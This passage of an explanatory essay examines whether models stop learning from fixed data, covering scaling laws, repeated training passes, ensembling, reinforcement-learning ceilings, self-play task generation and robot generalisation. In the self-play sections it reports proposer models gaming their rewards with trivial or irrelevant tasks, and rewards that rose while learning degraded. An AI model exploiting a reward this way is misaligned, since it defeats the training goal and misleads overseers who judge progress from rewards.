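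If $D$ stays fixed while the network grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches a floor of $E + B/D^b$. For one billion tokens, $D^{0.28}$ is about 331, so the third term is 1.24 and the floor is 2.93. For one hundred billion tokens, the third term is 0.34 and the floor is 2.03.

| Parameters | Loss with 1 billion tokens | Loss with 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.28 | 2.39 |
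| 10 billion | 3.09 | 2.19 |
| 100 billion | 3.00 | 2.11 |
| 1 trillion | 2.96 | 2.07 |
| no limit | 2.93 | 2.03 |

When trained on one billion tokens, a network with a trillion parameters has a loss only 0.13 lower than one with 10 billion. Using a hundred times more text reduces the lowest loss a network of any size can reach by 0.90.

The published constants were slightly wrong because the original team had rounded its exponents too much and its fitting program had stopped too early. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the results from the colours of the points in one of the original graphs and refitted the formula. They got $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $B = 2{,}085$, $a = 0.348$ and $b = 0.366$.

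The new constants give floors of 2.88 and 2.01, almost the same as before, but they change $E$ more. As a result, the predicted improvement from giving unlimited text to a very large model already trained on 100 billion tokens falls from 0.34 to 0.20.

A network of unlimited size is also far from anything anyone has trained. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to smaller training runs and used it to predict larger ones. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew.

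The formula's most important limitation for the claim about exhausted data is that it applies to a single pass through fresh text. Its floor includes everything a model fails to learn because it trains on each token only once, so a model that trains on the same text again can get below the floor.

### What repeated passes are worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured this with more than 400 training runs, some of which made as many as 1,500 passes through their data. They replaced $D$ in the formula with an effective amount of data,

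$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right),$$

where $U$ is the number of different tokens, $R$ is the number of repeats after the first pass, and $R^{*}$ is a constant that they estimated at about 15. Four passes are then worth about 3.7 times as much fresh text as one pass, and 16 passes are worth about 10.5 times as much. No number of passes is worth more than 16 times.

Their largest models fitted this pattern. A model with 8.7 billion parameters, trained for four passes through 44 billion tokens, had a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than the same model trained for one pass through 178 billion.

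By this formula, a billion tokens can have the effect of at most 16 billion. Putting 16 billion into the 2022 law lowers the floor from 2.93 to about 2.26. The estimate is rough because it combines two separately fitted formulas and leaves out a similar discount that Muennighoff and colleagues applied to very large networks.

With too many passes or too many parameters, real models began to memorise the training text, and their loss on other text rose instead of settling at a floor like this. Muennighoff and colleagues left this effect out of their formula because they expected suitable regularisation to prevent it.

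### Lower floors from the same text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues tested whether regularisation prevents it. They limited the training data to 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on compute. With standard settings, extra passes over the data and extra parameters both eventually made the models worse, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss they could reach this way was 3.75.

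The usual strength of weight decay in language models is 0.1. The team found that its two largest models needed 3.2, about thirty times as much. After they had also tuned the learning rate and the number of passes for each size, larger models were always better, and the loss followed

$$L = 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}},$$

with $N$ in billions. The floor had fallen from 3.75 to 3.43, and the formula puts the 1.4-billion-parameter model within about 0.04 of the new floor.

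The team then got below that floor of 3.43 by training several models separately on the same text, each from different random starting weights, and averaging their outputs. Three models of 300 million parameters each were enough, although no single model could reach 3.43 however large it was. So this floor, too, could have been mistaken for the limit of the data. One explanation is that each model learns a different subset of the useful patterns in the text.

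| Method, on the same 200 million tokens | Estimated lowest loss | Text the standard method would need |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Strong weight decay, ever larger models | 3.43 | 2.29 times as much |
| Averages of more and more 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 | – |
| Averages of more and more, ever larger models | 3.17 | 5.17 times as much |

Averaging models worked best when each was trained for more passes over the data, and with less weight decay, than would suit a single model. Each model memorised more of the training text, but averaging cancelled out many of their individual errors.

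All the losses in the table except the first are extrapolations to unlimited compute, and the last is extrapolated twice. The best result the team measured came from five models of 1.4 billion parameters each. The standard method would need 3.75 times as much text to match it. The advantage was similar with up to 1.6 billion tokens, but Hoffmann and colleagues' largest model was trained on 1.4 trillion, so the method is untested on the amounts of text developers use.

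A single model can keep most of the gain from running several. Kim and colleagues generated new text from the averaged outputs of eight models, then trained one 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of this and the original text. It kept 83 per cent of the improvement. Generating the text with just one 300-million-parameter model also helped. A new model of the same size then reached a loss of about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size without this step.

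The second result is surprising because, by the data processing inequality, text that a model generates from what it has learned contains no new information about language. The new model must therefore have made better use of the original text. One theory is that the process works like averaging two models, because the new model combines what its teacher learned with what it learns from its own random start.

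### Hundreds of passes with diffusion models

An ordinary language model reads from left to right and predicts the next token. A masked diffusion model hides a random selection of tokens and predicts them from the visible tokens on both sides. Each pass hides different tokens, so the same sentence gives the model a different prediction task each time.

Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 ordinary autoregressive models and 100 diffusion models on 25, 50 or 100 million tokens, for up to 800 passes over the data. The ordinary models did better at first but soon began to overfit. With 100 million tokens, they did best after 50 passes, while the diffusion models were still improving after 500 and ended with a lower loss. The constant $R^{*}$, which is about 15 for ordinary models, was about 500 for diffusion models.

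Later work attributes most of this advantage to the training settings. Prabhudesai and colleagues gave both kinds of model the usual weight decay of 0.1. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens and 257 million parameters.

| Weight decay | Ordinary model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

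With strong weight decay, the ordinary and diffusion models are about equal. The diffusion figures are upper limits on the true loss, so the ordinary model may not be ahead. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) had reached a similar conclusion, attributing the diffusion models' advantage mainly to hiding tokens at random and finding that ordinary models can match it with dropout and weight decay.

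Hiding tokens still helps a little on top of strong weight decay. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models on each text twice, once complete and once with random tokens hidden. This lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that, with 200 to 400 million tokens, the method helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much text. They also found that a shortage of text hurts large models more than small ones. The third term in the 2022 formula is the same for every model size, which is another reason to treat the formula's floors as approximate.

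### The newest results

Baron, Berman and colleagues showed in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (October 2026) that recipes for training on repeated data could still give worse results with more compute. They reproduced a recipe published earlier that year and used it on 100 million tokens. The loss reached a minimum of 3.35 at about $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations and then rose.

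One cause was that the recipe kept weight decay the same for every model. The team tried many settings on 110 combinations of model size, dataset size and number of passes, and found how the best weight decay changes with all three. It rises by almost 60 per cent when the number of passes doubles. The other cause was that the recipe trained only one model. According to the team's fitted formula, training two models and averaging them is better beyond about $2 \times 10^{19}$ operations, and the best number is about three at $10^{20}$ operations.

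With both changes, the loss was 3.27 at $10^{19}$ operations and just under 3.20 at $10^{20}$. The lower loss is about 0.15 below the older recipe's best, so the model's uncertainty about each token is equivalent to a choice among about 14 per cent fewer equally likely tokens. Adjusting the weight decay without averaging also lowered the loss, but it still rose again, at a higher level of compute than with the older recipe. With averaging as well, the loss was still falling at the largest compute budget the team tried.

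*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) improved on earlier results by adjusting the number of examples per update and by dividing the text into training sequences differently on each pass. It also reports that the best settings can require so many sequential updates that training takes impractically long. *q0* (2026) explores ways to use less compute than training separate models, such as combining copies saved at different points in a single run. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) studies using the compute to train a model on something else before ordinary text, but this adds data.

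In most of these experiments, the researchers trained new networks from scratch instead of further training one that had already stopped improving. When they continued with the standard method, loss on held-out text rose. A defender of the claim is therefore right that a network can learn all that one training method will teach it. But the text still contained more for networks of the same kind to learn, which could not be seen from the flat loss curves.

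### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with a fixed set of problems shows the same dependence on method. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained language models on about 52,000 maths problems. More compute meant more passes through the same problems. After every 100 updates, they tested the model on 1,000 other problems, with 16 answers to each, and recorded the share of answers that were correct. The results followed an S-shaped curve,

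$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}},$$

where $C$ is the compute used so far, $R_0$ is the starting result and $A$ is the ceiling. ($A$ and $B$ have nothing to do with the constants in the text formula.) When $C$ equals $C_{\text{mid}}$, the model has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose a model starts at 20 per cent and has a ceiling of 61 per cent, and that $B$ is 1. It reaches 40.5 per cent at $C_{\text{mid}}$, 57.3 per cent with ten times as much compute and 60.6 per cent with a hundred times as much. By then the model would seem to have learned all it could from the problems.

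But the ceiling depended on details of the method, most clearly on rounding error. The program that writes the answers and the program that updates the weights do arithmetic slightly differently, so they get slightly different probabilities from the same weights, and this distorts the updates. Using more precise numbers in the network's last layer in both programs raised the ceiling on the same problems from 52 to 61 per cent.

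Changing the update formula also raised the ceiling considerably. Other common adjustments, such as the order of the problems or how the advantages were scaled, mainly changed how quickly the model approached it. Some methods did better than others with little compute but had lower ceilings. A larger network also raised the ceiling. A much larger model overtook the standard one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, according to the summary in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

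Khatri and colleagues tested the curve by fitting it to the first half of a run that took 100,000 hours of processor time. The fitted curve closely predicted the second half. The run used their best method, which still had a ceiling of 61 per cent, far below a perfect score.

Later tests suggest more caution about finding the ceiling early. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the S-curve flattens only at a late stage that most training runs never reach. Before then, a curve with no ceiling, which rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in compute, fits the results about equally well. Both curves reliably predicted maths results up to about twice the compute used to fit them, but were less accurate for coding and planning. Runwal and colleagues also report that one of their models was still improving after hundreds of updates.

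A measured ceiling in reinforcement learning is therefore evidence about a particular combination of model, method and problems. It is weak evidence that nothing more can be learned from the problems, especially if the run ended before the curve had clearly flattened.

### Text and a solved game

No model is known to have learned everything in a large collection of text, and nobody knows exactly how low the loss could go. The values of 1.69 and 1.82 for $E$ are both extrapolations from the same experiments. Kim and colleagues got between 1.89 and 1.96, but they used different text and the limit depends on the text, so their figures don't contradict the other two.

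People learn language from far less text than these models do, which might mean that much more can be learned from a small dataset, though people also differ from the models in many other ways. The essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes training extremely large networks on small, varied datasets with strong regularisation and very large updates. It predicts that they will perform badly until late in training and then generalise much better than current models. The proposal is explicitly speculative.

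A tic-tac-toe dataset can contain every position, whereas any collection of text is a small sample of what people could write. Unlike text, tic-tac-toe also has an absolute limit, optimal play, which doesn't depend on the network or the training method. Jones's Hex programs reached the same kind of limit when their ratings levelled off at perfect play.

The methods that lower the loss on text could still help a tic-tac-toe network that has trained on only some of the positions. Suppose its accuracy on held-out positions stops improving at 95 per cent. An experimenter could train five new networks on the same positions, with stronger weight decay and different random starts, and average their outputs. If the average gets 98 per cent right, there was more to learn from the training positions than the first network had learned.

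Once a network plays every position correctly, extra compute can only make the same play more efficient, for example by training a smaller network to reproduce it.

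## What new games and self-made tasks add

A network that plays one game perfectly gets a learning signal again when the game changes. For example, the first player can force a win on a four-by-four board where three in a row still wins, but a tic-tac-toe network has never had to learn how. Suppose it chooses the winning move in some new position with probability 0.6. By the formula for the two-move game, the gradient there is 0.24. On the old board, where it chose the right move with probability 0.999, the gradient was about 0.001.

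The new game also can't be too hard for the network. If the network almost never finds a winning move, the gradient is as weak as it was when it played the old game perfectly.

### Whether tasks are the bottleneck

In a 2020 online discussion about general AI, one participant argued that researchers pay too little attention to training environments, meaning the tasks and data a network learns from. The participant's main evidence was that training on chess, Go and StarCraft had produced programs that could only play those games, even though people had expected the games to require general intelligence.

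The participant suggested asking how much better a generally capable network would score in an environment than a specialised one, and whether small training steps would lead to the general network. In tic-tac-toe, a general network has no advantage, because a lookup table already gets the best possible score.

Another participant replied that environments were not what held researchers back. The lack of a simulator had not stopped anyone from mastering Go, and GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, had not made one full pass through its training text. A third participant thought GPT-3 was limited by its architecture, and that a better design could go much further on the same text. The first participant accepted that the case for environments as the limit was weaker at present, but thought better ones might still have brought faster progress.

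The two sides had different kinds of task in mind. Experiments on repeated text support the replies, since better methods kept getting more out of the same data. But in a small solved game, the environment is the limit, because no method can improve on perfect play.

### From one fixed game to invented tasks

Self-play gives a network an opponent of about its own strength at every stage. On a single game, improvement stops once both sides play perfectly, because neither can then get a better result against the other.

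A system that also invents its tasks doesn't have this limit. One network, or one copy of it, proposes tasks and another tries to solve them. The proposer usually gets the highest reward for tasks that the solver solves about half the time. *SCOPE* (2026) trains language models on questions about documents, and its reward for difficulty peaks where $g(1-g)$ is largest, where $g$ is the solver's average score. The gradient in the two-move game has the same expression, which is zero for tasks the solver always or never solves.

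But a task of medium difficulty may still offer nothing to learn. Suppose the proposer invents a game in which a coin toss decides the winner, whatever moves the players make. No move is better than any other, so the solver can't improve. It keeps winning half its games, and the proposer keeps getting the maximum reward. A solver will keep improving only if it gets tasks that it hasn't mastered yet but can learn to do better.

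Proposers do find such loopholes. *SCOPE* uses a fixed copy of the original model to reject bad tasks, and without this filter the proposer wrote generic questions unrelated to the documents. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which self-play lasted only if the system controlled which tasks entered training and tied the reward to something real. If either safeguard failed, self-play usually collapsed.

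Self-made tasks are easier to use in mathematics and programming than in most subjects because a program can check the answers. For open-ended tasks such as creative writing, the proposer can't easily measure how often the solver succeeds. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that the tasks may then swing between trivial and far too hard, and that the proposer may keep returning to familiar kinds of task.

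In a small hobby experiment, James Brand, who describes himself as a non-specialist, trained Phi-1.5, a small language model, on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. *Let's teach an LLM to play a game* (Brand, 2026) reports that a model trained on three and four disks also learned to solve two-disk puzzles, and towards the end of training it began to solve some with five.

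He then trained the model on puzzles with up to six disks. After 5 million moves it solved about half of the harder five-disk puzzles, but it made no progress with six or seven disks. A full tower of six disks needs at least 63 moves, compared with 7 for three disks, so an untrained player rarely reaches the reward for finishing. The model also always played its most likely move during training, so it had little chance of finding a solution by accident.

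All the training puzzles ended on the second peg, so Brand also tested the model with other goals. When the disks had to end up on the first peg, the trained model did much worse than the untrained one. With the third peg as the goal, some runs improved greatly. He had no explanation for the difference. One small model is weak evidence, but changing the goal peg clearly affected this network's performance, even though the change looks trivial to a person.

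### Invented programming tasks that stop getting richer

In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied why systems that invent their own tasks often stop improving after a few rounds. They distinguish between a proposer that writes tasks, a solver that attempts them and a verifier that judges the answers. In one earlier system, Absolute Zero, the proposer tended to write trivial programs that return their input unchanged. Two others, R-Zero and Dr. Zero, peaked early and then got worse.

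The researchers' explanation is that such a system can keep producing tasks without giving the solver more to learn. They measured this with epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data.

The experiment used the Absolute Zero method to train a language model with 3 billion parameters on three kinds of programming task. In deduction, the solver gets a program and its input and must give the output. In abduction, it gets the program and the output and must find an input that produces that output. In induction, it gets only inputs and outputs and must write the program. The table gives the solver's reward and the epiplexity of the tasks, in thousands of bits, over nine rounds of self-play.

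| Round | Induction: reward | Induction: epiplexity | Abduction: reward | Abduction: epiplexity | Deduction: reward | Deduction: epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.30 | 76 | 0.15 | 49 | −0.04 | 146 |
| 2 | −0.28 | 77 | 0.57 | 49 | 0.27 | 156 |
| 3 | −0.27 | 459 | 0.73 | 49 | 0.24 | 149 |
| 4 | −0.23 | 460 | 0.78 | 163 | 0.22 | 157 |
| 5 | −0.16 | 77 | 0.85 | 50 | 0.27 | 45 |
| 6 | −0.20 | 77 | 0.90 | 178 | 0.22 | 45 |
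| 7 | −0.19 | 462 | 0.88 | 181 | 0.33 | 152 |
| 8 | −0.19 | 77 | 0.91 | 183 | 0.39 | 152 |
| 9 | −0.15 | 474 | 0.94 | 49 | 0.32 | 160 |

The solver's reward mostly rose, while epiplexity went up and down. In abduction, the reward was highest in the last round, when epiplexity was back at its starting level. According to Liu, Qi and colleagues, the solver became less capable and the proposer's problems became less varied, so someone who watched only the rewards would have wrongly thought that training was going well.

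The large swings in epiplexity may be due more to how it was measured than to the tasks. In each column, it jumps between two distant levels, with almost no values in between. To measure it, the researchers trained a network on the tasks for several passes and used the pass that gave the shortest total code. The estimate grows with every pass, partly because the network memorises answers. If the shortest code comes after two passes in one round and after three in the next, the estimate can jump even though the tasks have hardly changed. The results show that epiplexity didn't rise steadily, but they come from one small experiment, and the researchers say the measure isn't yet widely validated.

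The researchers also compared tasks written by different models. Stronger proposers wrote tasks with more learnable structure, and induction tasks contained much more of it than the other two kinds. As the solver grew from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the measured structure increased and then decreased. The researchers think the largest solvers memorised the tasks instead of learning their patterns.

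They propose three remedies, which they did not test. The first uses the fact that writing or checking a problem is often easier than solving it, as with factoring large numbers. A weak proposer can therefore train a stronger solver, but the proposer and verifier must then gain the solver's new ability so that the tasks keep up with it. The second is to give the model more parameters or more time to think as the tasks get richer. The third is to let the system choose what it needs from outside material, such as documents, because otherwise it can only work with what its weights already contain.

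A tic-tac-toe network would need the last remedy most, because it needs some way to describe other games. If it can propose only tic-tac-toe positions, it has at most 4,520 unfinished ones to choose from, and a perfect player has mastered them all.

### Simple games that improved a language model's reasoning

The best-known evidence that simple games can teach general skills comes from *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a form of poker with only three cards. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move and was rewarded only for the result of the game. Training lasted 400 updates with 128 samples each and included no maths problems. The figures below are averages over eight tests, mostly of maths and science.

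| Model | Before training | After self-play on the three games |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 61.8 |

Tic-tac-toe can explain only a small part of the smaller Qwen model's gain, because training on Kuhn poker alone raised the model's average to 43.4. Training it to copy 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the average to 39.7.

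The opponent also mattered. Training against random opponents led to collapse. Training against a fixed language model helped at first, but the gains levelled off once the learner found ways to exploit its opponent. Self-play gave better results on the reasoning tests.

Liu, Yu and colleagues also report that the self-play model kept winning 50 to 52 per cent of games against its own recent versions. This is weak evidence of continued learning, because a model that had stopped improving would also win about half.

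To see what carried over, the team had another language model look for three habits of reasoning in game transcripts and maths solutions. Late in training, working through cases one by one appeared in 72 per cent of the game transcripts and 71 per cent of the maths solutions. Calculating expected values appeared in 78 per cent of the transcripts but only 28 per cent of the solutions. This fits the idea that the games taught habits useful in maths, but it doesn't show that the games were necessary, because other training might have encouraged the same habits.

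*GameSmith* (2026) tested this by comparing three training methods: SPIRAL, a control without games, and its own method, which uses newly synthesised games. The table shows the percentages of correct answers.

| Model and test | Untrained | Control without games | SPIRAL | Synthesised games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH-500 | 63.2 | 75.5 | 73.4 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, logical reasoning | 54.9 | 84.1 | 85.5 | 83.4 |
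| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH-500 | 69.8 | 79.9 | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, logical reasoning | 78.1 | 94.7 | 90.8 | 95.4 |

Most of the improvement therefore didn't require games. On one of the other two models, training on games lowered the MATH-500 score from 40.0 to 31.6 with SPIRAL and to 38.8 with the synthesised games, while the control raised it to 50.1. But the synthesised games led to higher MATH-500 scores than SPIRAL's three games on all four models, which suggests that the choice of games matters.

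The size of the gain also depends on how researchers measure the starting model. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base scored 73.4 per cent on MATH-500, ten points more than *GameSmith* reports for the same model. By coincidence, *GameSmith* also reports 73.4 per cent for the model after SPIRAL training.

Qwen models are also unusually easy to improve. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), training the earlier Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for Llama and another family of models, or made them worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found a similar difference between Qwen and Llama and attributed much of the gain to memorisation. Given the first 60 per cent of a MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could complete the text more than half the time,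 while a Llama model could do so about 4 per cent of the time.

The explanation for SPIRAL's gains is still in dispute. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that random rewards can make useful behaviour that the starting model already has easier to draw out. Random rewards alone can't explain SPIRAL's results, because training against random opponents also gave partly random rewards, and it failed. But the small gain for Llama fits the objection that such training mainly draws out skills a model already has. SPIRAL is good evidence that a simple game can improve a pretrained language model, but it provides little evidence about a small network trained only on the game.

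### Inventing tasks from random weights

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* by starting with two networks that had random weights. One, the generator, writes short programs in a minimal programming language. Each program outputs a sequence of bytes, and the other network, the learner, trains to predict each byte from the ones before it. The language can in principle express any computation, so the generator has an unlimited supply of possible tasks.

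The team first considered rewarding the generator for sequences that were hard to predict, but a program can make a sequence hard to predict just by adding random bytes. They settled on a reward that compares a new sequence with what the learner has recently been learning. Leaving out a rescaling of the individual weights, it is

$$r = \big|\nabla L(y) \cdot \Delta\theta\big|,$$

where $\nabla L(y)$ is the gradient of the learner's loss on the new sequence $y$, and $\Delta\theta$ is the change in its weights since the halfway point of training so far.

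Suppose the learner has two weights, and only the first has changed since the halfway point, by 0.3. A sequence it has mastered has a gradient of about zero, so the reward is zero. A random sequence might have a gradient of 0.8 for the second weight and none for the first, so its reward is also zero. A sequence with a gradient of −0.5 for the first weight gives a reward of 0.15. The generator therefore gets the most reward for sequences that the learner hasn't mastered but that build on what it has been learning.

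The researchers then tested the learner on text, images, speech, music, DNA and mathematical sequences, none of which it had trained on. Its loss fell predictably as they used more compute for self-play. When they drew programs at random from the same language instead, the loss fell much more slowly. Most of the benefit therefore depended on choosing suitable tasks, not just on having all possible tasks available.

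Within 512 rounds, the generator had also written programs for the Fibonacci sequence and for geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. Random sampling would take more than 53,000 rounds on average to find any one of these families.

In another experiment, the team collected programs from the generator at different stages of training and trained new learners on them. Programs from later stages had higher epiplexity, and learners trained on them did better on text, audio and images. This is the steady rise that Liu, Qi and colleagues had looked for, although in much smaller networks and on a different kind of task.

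Cowsik and colleagues explain their results by splitting the data term of the scaling law for text, $B/D^b$, into two:

$$\frac{B}{D_{\text{facts}}^{\,b}} + \frac{C}{D_{\text{shared}}^{\,c}}.$$

Here $D_{\text{facts}}$ is the amount of information about a particular world or dataset, such as names and facts, and $D_{\text{shared}}$ is the amount of structure that many kinds of data share, such as repetition and nesting. Self-play can increase $D_{\text{shared}}$ but not $D_{\text{facts}}$. For example, it can't teach a network the name of the French capital. As a result, the loss can keep falling for a while, but it levels off higher than with real data. The formula is a proposed interpretation, and the experiments didn't measure the two quantities separately.

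These gains can't have come from a pretrained model. The comparison with random programs shows that the task generator produced much of the improvement. But real data influenced training indirectly, because the researchers used results on text and DNA to choose training settings. They also chose the reward after trying several others on a small scale. All the networks had fewer than 25 million parameters. Training on artificial grammars worked better for text and code.

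*CompassPlay* (2026) also uses gradients to choose tasks. When it trains a model on programming, it rewards the proposer for tasks whose gradients align with those from a fixed set of outside problems with known solutions. This gives the system a clearer direction, but people set that direction by choosing the problems.

### Text that a model writes for another model

Su and colleagues used epiplexity as a reward in an experiment with GPT-2, a language model from 2019. One copy of the model, the generator, wrote text, and another, the learner, trained on it. After each batch, the researchers rewarded the generator according to how much the learner's loss had fallen on all the text written so far.

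Including the older text was important. When the researchers measured improvement only on the current batch, the generator drifted towards text close to noise. When they rewarded it for predictable text, it repeated itself.

They then fine-tuned the learner on seven language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Its average score was 76.7, compared with 73.9 for the original GPT-2. A learner trained on text from a generator that never changed scored 76.0, so three-quarters of the gain came from extra training on GPT-2's own text, and the epiplexity reward added 0.7 points. Most of the total gain was on a single task, where the original model's results varied widely between runs. The learner also became slightly worse at predicting real text.

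When both networks started from random weights, the method gave no improvement. Su and colleagues conclude that the useful signal came from the pretrained weights.

This result need not contradict the one with random programs, because the two generators produce structure in very different ways. An untrained language model writes random strings of words, whose only patterns are accidental. Cowsik and colleagues' generator writes programs, and even a short random program can produce a regular sequence when run, so their method has some structure to build on from the start.

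A simple board game could provide similar structure. If a generator could vary the board size and the number of marks needed to win, each choice would give a new set of positions, with right answers determined by the rules. The experiments with programs suggest that a small network might keep learning from such games, but they don't show how much it would learn before the variations ran out.

### Robots that practise on more tasks

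*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of how the number of training tasks affects performance on new ones. The study started with a pretrained network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. A simulated robot arm had to pick up household objects in different rooms. The original network succeeded in about 30 per cent of attempts on the training tasks.

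The researchers trained the network further on 1 to 144 tasks and compared three methods. One trained the network to copy its own successful attempts. The other two used a critic, a second network that estimates how well an action will turn out. In the simpler of these, the original network stayed unchanged and generated 32 possible actions at a time, and the system carried out the one that the critic rated highest. The other method trained the original network to produce actions that the critic rated highly.

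All three methods improved performance on the tasks in training. After training on a single task, however, the robot became worse at picking up objects it hadn't practised with. As the number of training tasks grew, the two critic-based methods began to improve performance on new objects too. At best, the success rate was 58 percentage points higher than the original network's for familiar objects in new rooms, and 39 points higher for new objects. Copying successful attempts improved performance on new tasks much less.

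The kind of variety mattered as well as the amount. When the team trained the robot on one object in up to 16 rooms, it hardly got better at picking up new objects. Training on more objects helped with both new objects and new rooms.

The benefit was greatest for objects that resembled those in training. With the simpler critic-based method, success at picking up wine bottles rose from 24 to 44 per cent when the training set grew to 144 tasks and included soap dispensers and other bottle-like objects. With the other method, it rose only from 9 to 12 per cent, well below the original network's rate. Training on more tasks can improve average performance but worsen it on some unfamiliar objects.

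The pretrained network was essential because the method needs some successful attempts to learn from. But every run started with the same network, so its existing skills alone can't explain why training on one task caused forgetting and training on many caused improvement. The robot made 200 attempts at each task, so larger task sets also gave it more practice. More attempts per task brought little further improvement, which suggests that variety mattered more than the extra practice.

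On LIBERO, a second set of simulated tasks that differ much more from one another than those in the first set, the researchers saw forgetting but no comparable improvement on new tasks. Adding tasks doesn't automatically produce general ability, and nothing in these results suggests that a robot that has learned to pick up cups will get better at chess.

### The most advanced models

The most advanced AI models have continued to improve. The highest score on the Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. But developers changed the data, the amount of compute, the training methods and the tasks during this period. The rise is therefore evidence that capability can keep growing when all of these change, but we can't tell from it what would have happened to a model that had stayed on one fixed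 task.
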